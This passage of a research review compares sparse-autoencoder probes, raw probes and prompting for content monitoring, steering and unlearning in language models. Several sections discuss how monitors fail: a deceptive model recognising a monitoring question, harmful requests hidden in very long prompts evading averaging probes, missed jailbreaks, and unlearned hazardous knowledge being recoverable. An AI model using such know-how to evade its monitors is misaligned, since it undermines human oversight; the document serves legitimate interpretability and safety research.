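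One study compared prompted probes, plain linear probes and sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes on a version of GPT-4o. The tasks were to detect harassment, violence and incorrect answers to factual questions, and to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The test sets ranged from 522 passages for each moderation task to 2,030 answers for the factual questions. The SAE probe took the maximum activation of each of the SAE's roughly 512,000 latents over a passage, and used the 1,000 latents that differed most between the two classes.

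Tillman and Mossing say in a short post about the paper that SAE probes beat plain probes on most of the tasks. Prompted probes did better than SAE probes when labels were scarce and about equally well when labels were plentiful. Combining prompting with an SAE added little. Asking the model and using its answer was a strong baseline that needed no labels, but with enough training data, all the probes were much better at spotting incorrect factual answers.

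Tillman and Mossing therefore recommend prompted probing when it is practical to run the model a second time. When it isn't, they recommend SAE probes if the SAE can be trained in advance, and a plain linear probe otherwise.

The case for SAE probes weakens when the test data differ from the training data. The researchers trained probes on English passages and tested them on other languages, and ran a similar test across single messages and conversations. They ran both tests for two moderation categories, which gave four comparisons. In two of them, SAE probes did worse on the shifted data than plain probes that had scored equally well on familiar data. Prompted probes matched or beat the plain ones in all four.

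The plain probe also used only the last token, while the SAE probe used the whole passage. Averaging or max-pooling the raw activations did not help, but the researchers did not report a probe that learns which tokens to attend to. Kantamneni and colleagues found that such a probe removed much of the SAE's apparent lead. Pooling also mattered for film reviews, where max-pooled SAE probes did worse than last-token methods when labels were scarce, apparently because the last token already held most of the information about sentiment.

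Tillman and Mossing did not fine-tune a model for their tasks as a comparison, but they mention informally that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a different and larger data set, matched or slightly exceeded their best methods on harassment and violence.

When prompted probing is used to monitor for deception, a model that has learned to deceive might also recognise the monitoring question and behave differently. A plain probe avoids this risk because it adds nothing to the conversation. Prompted probing can also generalise poorly. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported nearly perfect results with their follow-up question, but the same approach scored only 0.43–0.58 on new types of lie when Moustafa and colleagues tested it on Gemma.

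### Personal data in customers' messages

The best evidence for SAE probes under a realistic distribution shift comes from Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), which describes a commercial filter that detects names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to an AI agent. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, did not want to train on its customers' personal data, so the filter had to be trained on messages written by a language model and then work on real messages in English and Japanese.

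The filter runs Llama 3.1 8B alongside the main model and classifies every token using activations from layer 12. The SAE had 32,768 latents. Goodfire and Rakuten cared most about recall, the share of personal data that the filter finds. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes, which had higher recall on real messages than any of the probes on raw activations and lost less performance when moved from synthetic to real data.

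A fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, matched the SAE probes when a detection had to cover exactly the right tokens, and beat them when covering half of the tokens was enough. Goodfire acknowledges this but argues that probes are convenient, because a company that already runs the extra model can add more detectors with almost no extra computation.

The SAE probe's F1 score was 96%, compared with 51% when the researchers simply prompted the same Llama model to find personal data. The probe was also 10 times cheaper than GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1, which performed about as well. These figures are good arguments for probing in general, but not for using SAEs over raw activations, because a raw probe on the same model would have been just as cheap.

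Some of the SAE probes' advantage over raw probes may come from tree-based classifiers handling raw activations badly. The SAE probe used a random forest and the main raw probe used boosted trees, the classifiers that had worked best for each kind of input. Both use decision trees, which benefit most when single coordinates match concepts. Attention probes on raw activations, which can combine many coordinates in one step, held up better on real messages than the tree-based raw probes, but not as well as the SAE probes.

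Goodfire is an interpretability company, so it has a commercial interest in SAEs being deployed successfully. Its account is more credible because it reported the fine-tuned model's results, but no one outside the project can repeat the test on Rakuten's private messages.

### Why the results differ

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | What the probe classifies | Main raw baseline | Shift | Better on shifted data |
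|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Whole request | Linear probe | New data sets and disguises | Raw |
| Fomin | Whole prompt | Linear probe, last token | Unseen data sets | Raw |
| Moustafa and colleagues | Whole answer | Linear probe, average over tokens | Other types of lie | About equal |
| Tillman and Mossing | Whole passage | Linear probe, last token | Other languages and formats | Raw in two of four cases |
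| Goodfire | Single token | Boosted trees | Synthetic to real messages | SAE |

The task is probably an important part of the explanation. A phone number is concrete and occupies a few tokens, and an SAE may well have latents for it. Whether a request is harmful depends on how its parts fit together. A question about poisons is harmless in one context and dangerous in another, and the SAE may have no latent for the difference. The two kinds of shift also affect the concept being detected differently. A real phone number looks much like a synthetic one even in an unfamiliar message, whereas a disguise is meant to make a harmful request look like something else.

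Goodfire suggests that its shift was also larger than those in earlier work. There is no common scale for comparing the shifts, but size alone is unlikely to explain the different results, because Fomin's raw probe lost a good deal of accuracy on unseen data sets and still beat the SAE probe.

Goodfire's SAE was relatively small, with eight latents per activation dimension, while most earlier studies used about 32. A larger SAE tends to split a concept into more specific latents. If it had one latent for Japanese addresses and another for American ones, a probe trained mostly on American addresses could miss the Japanese ones. The smaller size may have contributed to Goodfire's results, but it is a weak explanation by itself, because Kantamneni and colleagues found that the number of latents made little difference, and Tillman and Mossing got fairly good results with the largest SAE in the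 table.

Language may matter more. On data like the training set, Goodfire's SAE probes beat raw probes in Japanese and mixed-language tests but not in English, the language of most earlier studies. The Japanese test used a different version of the model and a different SAE, so it does not isolate the effect of language. Pooling can explain much of the advantage in OpenAI's study but little of it in Goodfire's, where every probe had to classify individual tokens.

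Goodfire could fairly easily test how much the classifier matters by training the same regularised logistic regression on raw activations and on latents, then scoring both on the real messages. If the gap nearly disappeared, the choice of classifier would be its main cause.

*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports another positive result, for a monitor that can stop a harmful answer while the model is still writing it. The monitor uses about 32 latents that were more active on unsafe texts than on safe ones. At each token it adds up their activations, weighted by how well each latent separated the two kinds of text. Its average F1 score on model responses was 84.3, compared with 77.0 for the best competing monitor that works during generation. The main comparison doesn't include a probe on raw activations, so this result can't settle whether latents work better than one.

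That lead comes entirely from one of the three data sets:

| Data set of responses | NExT-Guard | Best score among the competing monitors |
|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | 88.8 | 63.7 |
| BeaverTails | 81.2 | 84.6 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 82.9 | 82.7 |

Every other monitor did badly on SafeRLHF, which suggests that its labels follow a different standard of harm from the one those monitors had learned. Fang and colleagues chose their latents using labelled examples from public safety benchmarks. If those benchmarks included SafeRLHF, the method could have learned its standard, and a linear probe trained on the same examples might have too.

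### Monitors in production

Even the raw probe in DeepMind's 2025 test, with an AUROC of 0.999, was far from ready for use. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes at DeepMind on requests for help with cyberattacks, including some hidden in prompts of up to about a million tokens. The overall error in this table counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

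| Monitor | Attacks missed in long prompts | Known jailbreaks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 70.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 2.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe on short windows | 3.0% | 2.4% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 8.7% | 2.04% |

Averaging token scores fails on long prompts because the harmless text outweighs the request. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 4, every other token scores −1, and the monitor raises an alarm above zero. A request of 20 tokens followed by 20 tokens of code averages 1.5, so the monitor catches it. If 900,000 tokens of code follow the same request, the average is almost exactly −1 and the monitor misses it. A probe that scores short windows of text and keeps the highest result still returns 4. However, taking a maximum can cause more false alarms on long prompts,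 because they contain more text that could score high by chance. One probe that kept only the highest-scoring tokens flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

The best arrangement combined a probe with a language model. The probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide. Google used these findings when it deployed probes in Gemini. All the probes in the study used raw activations.

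In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) reached a similar view of when probes are useful. On responses from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, four kinds of raw probe had AUROCs of 0.965–0.982, while two language models trained to detect unsafe text scored 0.995 and 0.996. The probes took far less compute to run. The gap in performance was larger in practice. When the researchers set each threshold to allow 5% false alarms on a calibration set, the probe with the highest AUROC wrongly flagged 19% of safe test responses, compared with about 6% for each language model.

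## Steering model output and removing knowledge

A developer can also use an SAE latent to change what a model writes. If a latent represents poetry, strengthening it should make the model write poetry, and suppressing it should prevent that. This is a harder test than detection because the latent has to cause the output, not just correlate with the concept. Steering also has to be compared with a different alternative, prompting, since a user can ask a chatbot for a poem.

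### Changing a single latent

Clamping a latent changes the activation only along that latent's direction, as long as we add the SAE's reconstruction error back afterwards. If we don't, the rest of the model runs on the SAE's imperfect reconstruction of the activation, which could make the output worse even if we hadn't edited any latents.

Instead of clamping the latent, some researchers skip the encoder and add the same multiple of the latent's direction to every token. The two methods do much the same thing when used to strengthen a concept, but they differ when used to remove one, because clamping to zero subtracts the direction from each token only in proportion to the latent's activation there.

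### The AxBench comparison

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known benchmark for SAE steering. A chat model receives an ordinary instruction, such as to write a poem, and each method has to make the response include an unrelated concept, such as baseball. The paper tested the methods on the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from existing descriptions of SAE latents, so every concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it.

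The main methods were:

- **Prompting.** A language model writes an instruction to include the concept, which goes before the user's instruction.
- **LoRA.** This common form of fine-tuning trains a small set of additional weights on texts that contain the concept.
- **LoReFT.** This method trains on the same kind of texts but learns a small edit to the activations.
- **ReFT-r1.** This method learns a direction for both detecting the concept and steering towards it.
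- **Difference in means.** The steering direction is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it.
- **SAE.** The steering direction is that of the matching latent.

A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept ($C$), followed the instruction ($I$) and was fluent ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

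$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C}+\frac{1}{I}+\frac{1}{F}}$$

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. A fluent poem about the sea that never mentions baseball is rated 0, 2 and 2, so it scores 0, although the ordinary average of its ratings is 1.33. A poem that mentions baseball awkwardly might get 1, 2 and 2, for a score of 1.5. Steering strength therefore matters, because a weak push leaves the concept out and a strong one can reduce the text to "baseball baseball baseball", which also scores 0.

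These are the average scores on Gemma-2-9B, for concepts from two layers of the model:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latent | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latent chosen with labels | 0.186 | 0.143 |

If every successful response scored 1.5, an average of 0.191 would mean that about one response in eight succeeded.

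Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects the concepts in text. Difference in means had an average AUROC of about 0.94, and the SAE latents about 0.70. Using labelled examples to choose the latents raised the SAE score to about 0.92. It made almost no difference to steering, so a latent that detects a concept well is evidently not always effective for steering the model towards it.

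### Latents that read and latents that write

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) give an explanation for this in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. Some latents mainly respond to patterns in the input, while others mainly influence which tokens the model produces next. People usually label a latent by reading the texts that activate it, which shows what input it responds to but little about how it affects the output.

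The researchers measure the two roles separately. For each latent, they first multiply its direction by the model's output matrix to find the 20 tokens that it promotes most. The input score is the share of the latent's strongest activations that fall on those same tokens. For the output score, they give the model a neutral opening ("In my experience,"), strengthen the latent a great deal, and look at the promoted token that now ranks highest. If that token has rank $r$ in a vocabulary of size $|V|$ and probability $p$, the score is approximately

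$$S_{out} = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

One latent in Gemma-2-2B had an input score of 0.82 for the word "primary" and an output score of almost zero. Strengthening it produced no text related to "primary" until it was strengthened so much that the model repeated "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". Another latent had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for "hair". Strengthening it moderately led the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Few latents scored high on both measures. High input scores were typical of early layers, and high output scores were typical of the last third of the model.

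On AxBench, Arad and colleagues discarded the latents with low output scores and averaged over the rest:

| Latents kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

They describe this as a nearly threefold improvement over the original SAE results. But their scores were already much higher than those results before they discarded anything, and selection multiplied the scores by only 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may account for the rest of the improvement. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and averaged the ratings in a different order.

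The score depends on whether the ratings are averaged before or after taking the harmonic mean. Suppose one response has the concept but is gibberish, with ratings of 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 0 for fluency, and another is fluent but lacks the concept, with ratings of 0, 2 and 2. AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each response first, so both score 0 and the average is 0. Arad and colleagues averaged each rating over the responses first, which gives 1, 2 and 1, and a harmonic mean of 1.2. Their procedure never gives a lower score than AxBench's, and it can give a positive score to a latent that never produces a good response.

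A more basic problem is that AxBench pairs each concept with one latent, so discarding a latent also discards its concept. The improved SAE scores therefore cover only the concepts that turned out to be steerable, while the scores for LoRA and the other methods cover all of them. In a sample of latents from every layer, an output score cutoff of 0.01 removed about 60%. The output score is still useful for identifying latents that are unlikely to work, and it takes only about six seconds per latent to compute, but it doesn't help a developer whose concept has no good latent.

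### Relabelling the latents

Language models had written the descriptions after reading a latent's strongest examples, and Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that many were wrong. They replaced them with tags that people had given to their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on the sports forum.

They measured the share of each post on which each latent was active and predicted the tag when that share exceeded a threshold. They scored the predictions with a version of F1 that corrects for how common a tag is. A high score requires the latent to be active on most posts with the tag and inactive on most others. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs.

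Steering Gemma-2-9B with these pairs worked much better than with the original descriptions. On several forums it came close to the AxBench score for LoRA. This held at layer 32 and also at layer 17, which the researchers had not used to develop the method. Dropping the output-score requirement made only a modest difference, so better labels seem to account for most of the improvement.

The comparison with LoRA favors the SAE because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA scores from AxBench and did not train LoRA on the new concepts. These concepts may be easier, since a tag like "baseball" is simpler than most machine-written descriptions. Prompting also improved with the new labels and remained ahead overall. When the researchers measured only whether the concept appeared, the gap between steering and prompting had mostly closed. Steering therefore lost mainly on fluency or on following the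 instruction, and the researchers describe steering as a controlled way of damaging the model.

A later paper presents its tuning of the steering strength for each latent, with 20 instructions and repeated cross-validation, as a departure from AxBench. But in AxBench, Wu and colleagues also chose a strength for each concept, using only ten instructions, five to choose it and five to test it. The later paper's more careful tuning may have helped, but tuning per latent can't explain its improved results by itself, since AxBench did that too.

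Jørgensen and Hansen also found responses that matched the label but received a concept rating of 0 from the judge. In a small trial, students tended to give higher scores than the judge on some ratings, but they did not clearly favour one steering method.

### Whether interpretable SAEs steer better

If monosemantic features make steering easier, SAEs with more interpretable latents should steer models better. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe each latent from examples and then predict which new texts would activate it. They measured steering with the AxBench ratings.

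The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a Kendall's rank correlation of 0.30 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). The more interpretable SAE was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and there was no clear correlation among those with 520 or more active latents per token. Jørgensen and Hansen, by contrast, found that sparser and less sparse SAEs were about equally good at steering.

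A weak correlation makes sense because this measure of interpretability depends only on which texts activate a latent. An SAE could get a perfect score even if its latents had no effect on the output.

Wang and colleagues then strengthened each latent, measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens, and used that measure to select latents. On Gemma-2-2B, the steering score rose from 0.133 without selection to 0.328, compared with 0.233 when they selected by output score. Their method also scored higher on the other two models, although only by 0.289 to 0.255 on Gemma-2-9B. They tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the best, which may inflate the result.

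They report that the correlation between interpretability and usefulness disappears once they select good latents. But they correlated interpretability with the percentage gain from selection, not with the final steering score, which weakens the evidence. Suppose selection raises one SAE's score from 0.10 to 0.30 and another's from 0.20 to 0.40. The first gains 200% and the second only 100%, yet the second steers better both before and after selection. A near-zero correlation with the gain therefore doesn't show that interpretability is irrelevant to how well the selected latents steer.

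### Labels that fail at other strengths

Even a latent that affects the output may not do what its label suggests. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a latent in the small model Qwen3-1.7B that was active on texts where an AI says it is only an AI. Without steering, such disclaimers appeared in 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity. They disappeared when the latent was steered at the highest strength, although its label suggests they would become more common. At half that strength, the model adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher, but only a minority of these answers were fully coherent.

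A similar latent in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner example. When the researchers steered against its direction, the model replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we" and remained coherent. It is unclear how common such switches are. A planned search through 50 latents in Qwen found no other coherent case, but it had little chance of finding one because most steering strengths that changed the model's style also damaged its text.

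The same study found a side effect that tests of single latents would miss. Three latents in Qwen were connected with philosophy, disclaimers and wonder. With any one of them suppressed, the model could still write a recipe for tomato soup. When the researchers suppressed all three, it wrote a recipe template with placeholders instead of ingredients. Their detector found placeholders in 7 of 72 responses, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they steered the model equally strongly in random directions. The latents apparently share a role that any two of them can fill.

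Common checks for broken text, which test for loops and unusual lengths, missed much of the damage. In some settings they flagged no problems even though the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal. Studies that rely on these checks may therefore underestimate the side effects of steering.

### Combining neighbouring latents

An SAE often splits a concept among several latents, so steering with one of them may use only part of the concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) starts with the latents that differ most between positive and negative examples. It then adds lower-ranked latents that point in similar directions, with less weight on those further in direction from the first group.

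The table shows how often each method achieved the desired sentiment or avoided toxic text:

| Steering method | Llama-2-7B: sentiment | Llama-2-7B: non-toxic | Gemma-2-2B: sentiment | Gemma-2-2B: non-toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2% | 62.8% | 38.5% | 62.5% |
| Difference in means, no SAE | 45.0% | 67.9% | 42.5% | 70.8% |
| Linear probe direction | 47.6% | 71.4% | 44.8% | 63.5% |
| SAE latents with the largest differences | 59.7% | 80.8% | 46.9% | 73.8% |
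| The same, with neighbours | 62.7% | 85.3% | 47.5% | 73.8% |

Adding neighbours usually helped a little. The comparison between the SAE and the methods without one matters more, because all of them could use the same labelled examples. The SAE did better in all four columns, by a wide margin on Llama. It had no advantage in a third task on Gemma, which involved conflicts between what the model had learned and the information in a supplied text. Plain difference in means succeeded 60.3% of the time on that task, and the SAE with neighbours 59.7%.

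These results give some support to the idea that separation is a helpful bias. But the largest improvement in sentiment on Llama also lowered the fluency score from 4.37 to 3.95. Liu and colleagues did not include prompting or fine-tuning in this comparison.

### What remains of the AxBench verdict

No reply has overturned the finding that prompting steers best. Even with better labels, SAE steering did not match prompting overall, and prompting will probably improve as models get better at following instructions. The comparison may be unfair because developers train chat models to follow prompts, but a developer choosing a method has no reason to ignore that training.

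Many of the early failures to steer models with SAEs came from latents that had the wrong label or little influence on the output. A carefully chosen latent can probably steer about as well as LoRA did in AxBench. However, most of the studies that reported better steering looked for concepts the SAE could steer, rather than starting with a given concept as AxBench did and a user normally would. No one has yet shown that SAEs match fine-tuning on a fixed list of concepts when both methods have the same labels.

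The ranking of SAEs below difference in means looks least secure. AxBench used one latent per concept, and Liu and colleagues got better results than difference in means by combining many. A fair test would also make the methods steer equally strongly, since stronger steering can produce more of the concept and more damage. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) do this in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* by setting each method's strength so that all of them shift the model's output probabilities by the same amount.

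Unlike prompting, SAE steering can also help researchers test whether a latent's label is accurate. If strengthening the latent produces the concept in its label, this is evidence that the label describes something the model uses, not just a pattern in the examples someone read.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

Prompting is a weaker alternative for unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge from a model. Telling the model not to discuss a dangerous subject leaves the knowledge in place, and a determined user may get around the instruction.

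In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove knowledge related to biological weapons from two small Gemma models. They looked for latents that were often active on texts about the subject but rarely on ordinary encyclopedia articles. They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions. To exclude lucky guesses, they used only those that a model had answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. For the first model, this left 172 of 1,273 questions.

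Clamping the latents to zero did not work. In one example, the model remained more than 99% confident in the correct answer after the researchers had switched off a relevant latent. To change the answer, they had to clamp it to about −20, well below the zero that represents the concept's absence, although its highest strength on such questions was only about 11. The model was then more than 99% confident in a wrong answer. A model that had lost the knowledge would probably guess, so "unlearning" is a doubtful name for this effect.

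Farrell and colleagues found that clamping 10 to 20 latents removed a large share of the correct answers. They compared this with RMU, a method that fine-tunes a model to disrupt its activations on hazardous texts while preserving them on ordinary ones. At similar levels of unlearning, the SAE method did more harm than RMU to answers about subjects such as history and geography, but less to the prediction of ordinary web text. They concluded that SAEs, or the way people intervene on them, would have to improve a lot to compete with fine-tuning.

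In another test, they kept the original latents as triggers but pushed the model in random directions whenever these were active. This was much less effective in the newer model, but it reduced correct answers just as well in the older one. The older model's result suggests that the SAE was serving mainly as a detector, and that almost any large disturbance at those moments would have reduced correct answers.

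The knowledge also stays in the weights, so anyone who can run the model without the SAE can recover it. The method could still be useful to a company that lets people use a model only through its own servers. RMU changes the weights but doesn't necessarily erase the knowledge either. Farrell and colleagues cite an earlier finding that removing one direction from an RMU model's activations restores a significant part of the knowledge it had apparently lost.

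### Larger dictionaries for forgetting

Farrell and colleagues suggested that wider SAEs with more specific latents might do better. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) tested this in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*. They taught four models about fictional authors, then tried to make each model forget one author at a time while remembering the others. For each author, they weakened the 50 to 500 latents most specific to texts about that author.

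Their measure of success is selectivity, which is essentially the increase in the model's prediction loss on the author to be forgotten, divided by the increase on the authors to be kept:

| Model | SAE with 4,000 latents | SAE with 64,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.34 | 2.03 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.55 | 3.48 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.08 | 5.52 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.08 | 6.06 |

Larger SAEs helped the two largest models most. In GPT-2 Large, the latents relevant to the author to be forgotten also overlapped less with those relevant to the other authors, which fits the idea that more latents allow a cleaner separation. In GPT-2 Small, the overlap instead rose to almost 100%.

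Better reconstruction could explain part of the improvement. As Hatua and colleagues describe their method, they replace the activation with the decoder's output and do not add back the reconstruction error. Suppose weakening the latents raises the loss by 0.5 on the forgotten author and 0.1 on the others, for a selectivity of 5. If the SAE's reconstruction error adds another 2 to both, the selectivity falls to 2.5 divided by 2.1, or about 1.2, although the latents are just as specific. A larger SAE that reconstructs the activations better would then look more selective even if its latents were no more specific.

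Selectivity also doesn't measure how much the model has forgotten. Increases of 0.005 and 0.001 give nearly the same ratio as 0.5 and 0.1, but the first pair would hardly change what the model writes. The study did not include methods without SAEs, so it doesn't show whether larger dictionaries close the gap with fine-tuning. Hatua and colleagues warn against presenting their method as certified deletion, because clever prompts might still recover the information.

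### Keeping regular expressions out of code

SAEs have done better at suppressing a narrow behavior. *Sieve* (Karvonen et al., 2024) describes a case study with the start-up Benchify, which wanted a model to write code without regular expressions. Ablating the relevant SAE latents suppressed these expressions with fewer side effects than the baselines. A regular expression has a distinctive form, so one or a few latents can plausibly cover it. SHIFT, which deleted gender latents, also had a fairly narrow target. Knowledge of a whole scientific subject is likely to involve many more latents, and if only some are deleted, the rest may be enough to preserve the knowledge, as with the three latents in Qwen.

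Readers of the study wondered whether the baselines could have been stronger. One guessed that someone skilled at generating training data could train a probe that beats the SAE, since examples of regular expressions are tedious but not fundamentally hard to collect. Another proposed checking the code every hundred tokens or so and, if a regular expression had appeared, going back, inserting a comment telling the model not to use one, and letting it continue.

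Going back a short way may not be enough, because the model has often committed to an approach by then. It may not have imported the modules or created the variables that a different solution needs, so the program might have to discard a whole block of code. Steering avoids this by acting while the model is still choosing its approach. Benchify had not put the method into production because it was prioritising other parts of its software. A simple text search can recognise a regular expression, but Karvonen and colleagues expected steering to be most practical for behaviour that such a search can't recognise.

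## Why good reconstruction does not guarantee useful features

SAEs may have lost so many of these comparisons because current SAEs are bad at finding a model's features, in which case better training could change the results. Another possibility is that the goal itself is flawed, because even a perfect list of a model's features would not make the tasks much easier. The evidence for flaws in current SAEs is more direct, since researchers can build data with known features and check whether an SAE finds them.

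### Recovering known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built synthetic activations with 100 coordinates. Each activation was a sum of about 20 features from a set of 3,200, and each feature had its own random direction. They trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time to match the data. They then compared each feature's direction with that of the closest latent by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

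When all the features were equally common, three of the four types of sparse autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a similarity above 0.8. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic test, where some features were much more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

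Reconstruction error gives common features more weight, which explains part of the second result. Feature frequencies ranged from about 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 16, distributed so that the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences. An SAE that learned only those features could explain roughly half of the variance. This weighting can't explain the first test, where the SAEs must have found other directions that rebuild the activations fairly well, which is easier when thousands of directions share 100 dimensions.

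TopK's success shows that the failure is avoidable. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its strict limit on active latents allows fewer wrong solutions. But TopK did not stand out in their tests on real language models.

### What the random baselines prove

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE scores if part of it stays random. They trained three handicapped versions:

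- **Frozen decoder.** The latents' directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's weights stay random, and the SAE learns only activation thresholds and the decoder.

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. In the editing test, the researchers swap latents between two names, such as Paris and Tokyo. A good score means the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

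| SAE | Variance explained | Probe on one latent | Probe on five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen latents were also almost as easy to describe as the trained ones, with interpretability scores of about 0.88 and 0.90.

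Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. The headline figures use the best baseline for each task, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on every task. With three training runs per setting, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

The baselines are also less random than they sound. A probe reads the encoder's output, and the frozen-decoder SAE has a trained encoder. The soft-frozen directions have room to learn too. If $r$ is a latent's random starting direction and $f$ is a feature's direction at right angles to it, the constraint allows the latent to move to

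$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. In a layer with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction would typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

The frozen encoder is the closest to a set of random detectors. Its score of 0.638 is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, probably because the best of 73,728 random latents will partly match almost any concept. Probes on the model's raw coordinates score about 0.65 in the same layer. Training therefore seems to improve single latents, but only by about seven or eight percentage points of accuracy.

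These results show that a good score on the standard tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found the features a model uses. They don't show that trained latents are meaningless, since a trained SAE and a partly random one can pass an easy test for different reasons. The researchers describe their findings as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider et al., 2026) found that SAE latents separated concepts better than the neurons of two language models did, and gave researchers more precise control when they partly suppressed a concept.

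### Splitting and absorption

Even when an SAE finds roughly the right directions, its latents can fail to activate when they should. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption* using the first letter of a word, a concept that is easy to check.

In feature splitting, several specific latents replace a general one. For example, one SAE had one latent for words starting with a capital "L" and another for words starting with a lowercase "l". This is fairly harmless, because a person can find both latents and combine them.

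Feature absorption is harder to notice. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, one latent seemed to represent "starts with S". It activated on most words that start with S but not on "short", where a latent for that specific word activated instead.

The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose "starts with S" has the direction $s$ and "short" has the direction $h$, at right angles and each of length 1. The word "short" then produces the activation $s + h$. An SAE can rebuild it in two ways:

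| | Active latents | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | $s$ at strength 1 and $h$ at strength 1 | 2 |
| Absorption | $s + h$ at strength 1 | 1.41 |

Both reconstructions are perfect, but absorption has the lower penalty because the direction $s + h$ has a length of only 1.41. Training therefore favours an SAE whose "starts with S" latent still activates on words such as "snake" but does not activate on "short".

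Chanin and colleagues checked that the real "short" latent had taken over the information about the first letter. Its direction was about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's was, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" component. Deleting it strongly reduced the model's tendency to name the correct letter. After the researchers removed that component from the latent's direction, deleting the latent no longer had a significant effect.

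"A is for Absorption" reproduced absorption in a simulation with four features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When a specific feature could occur only together with a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. The paper also found absorption in every SAE it tested on real models, and absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Making SAEs larger is therefore unlikely to fix the problem.

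Absorption is a serious problem for detectors. A latent for deception might fail to fire on one particular kind of lie, and someone who read only the latent's strongest examples would never see the failure. A probe on many latents can detect these exceptions by including the more specific latents that fire on them, but it then needs labelled examples of each exception. This may be one reason SAE probes have not reduced the number of labels needed.

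### Matryoshka SAEs

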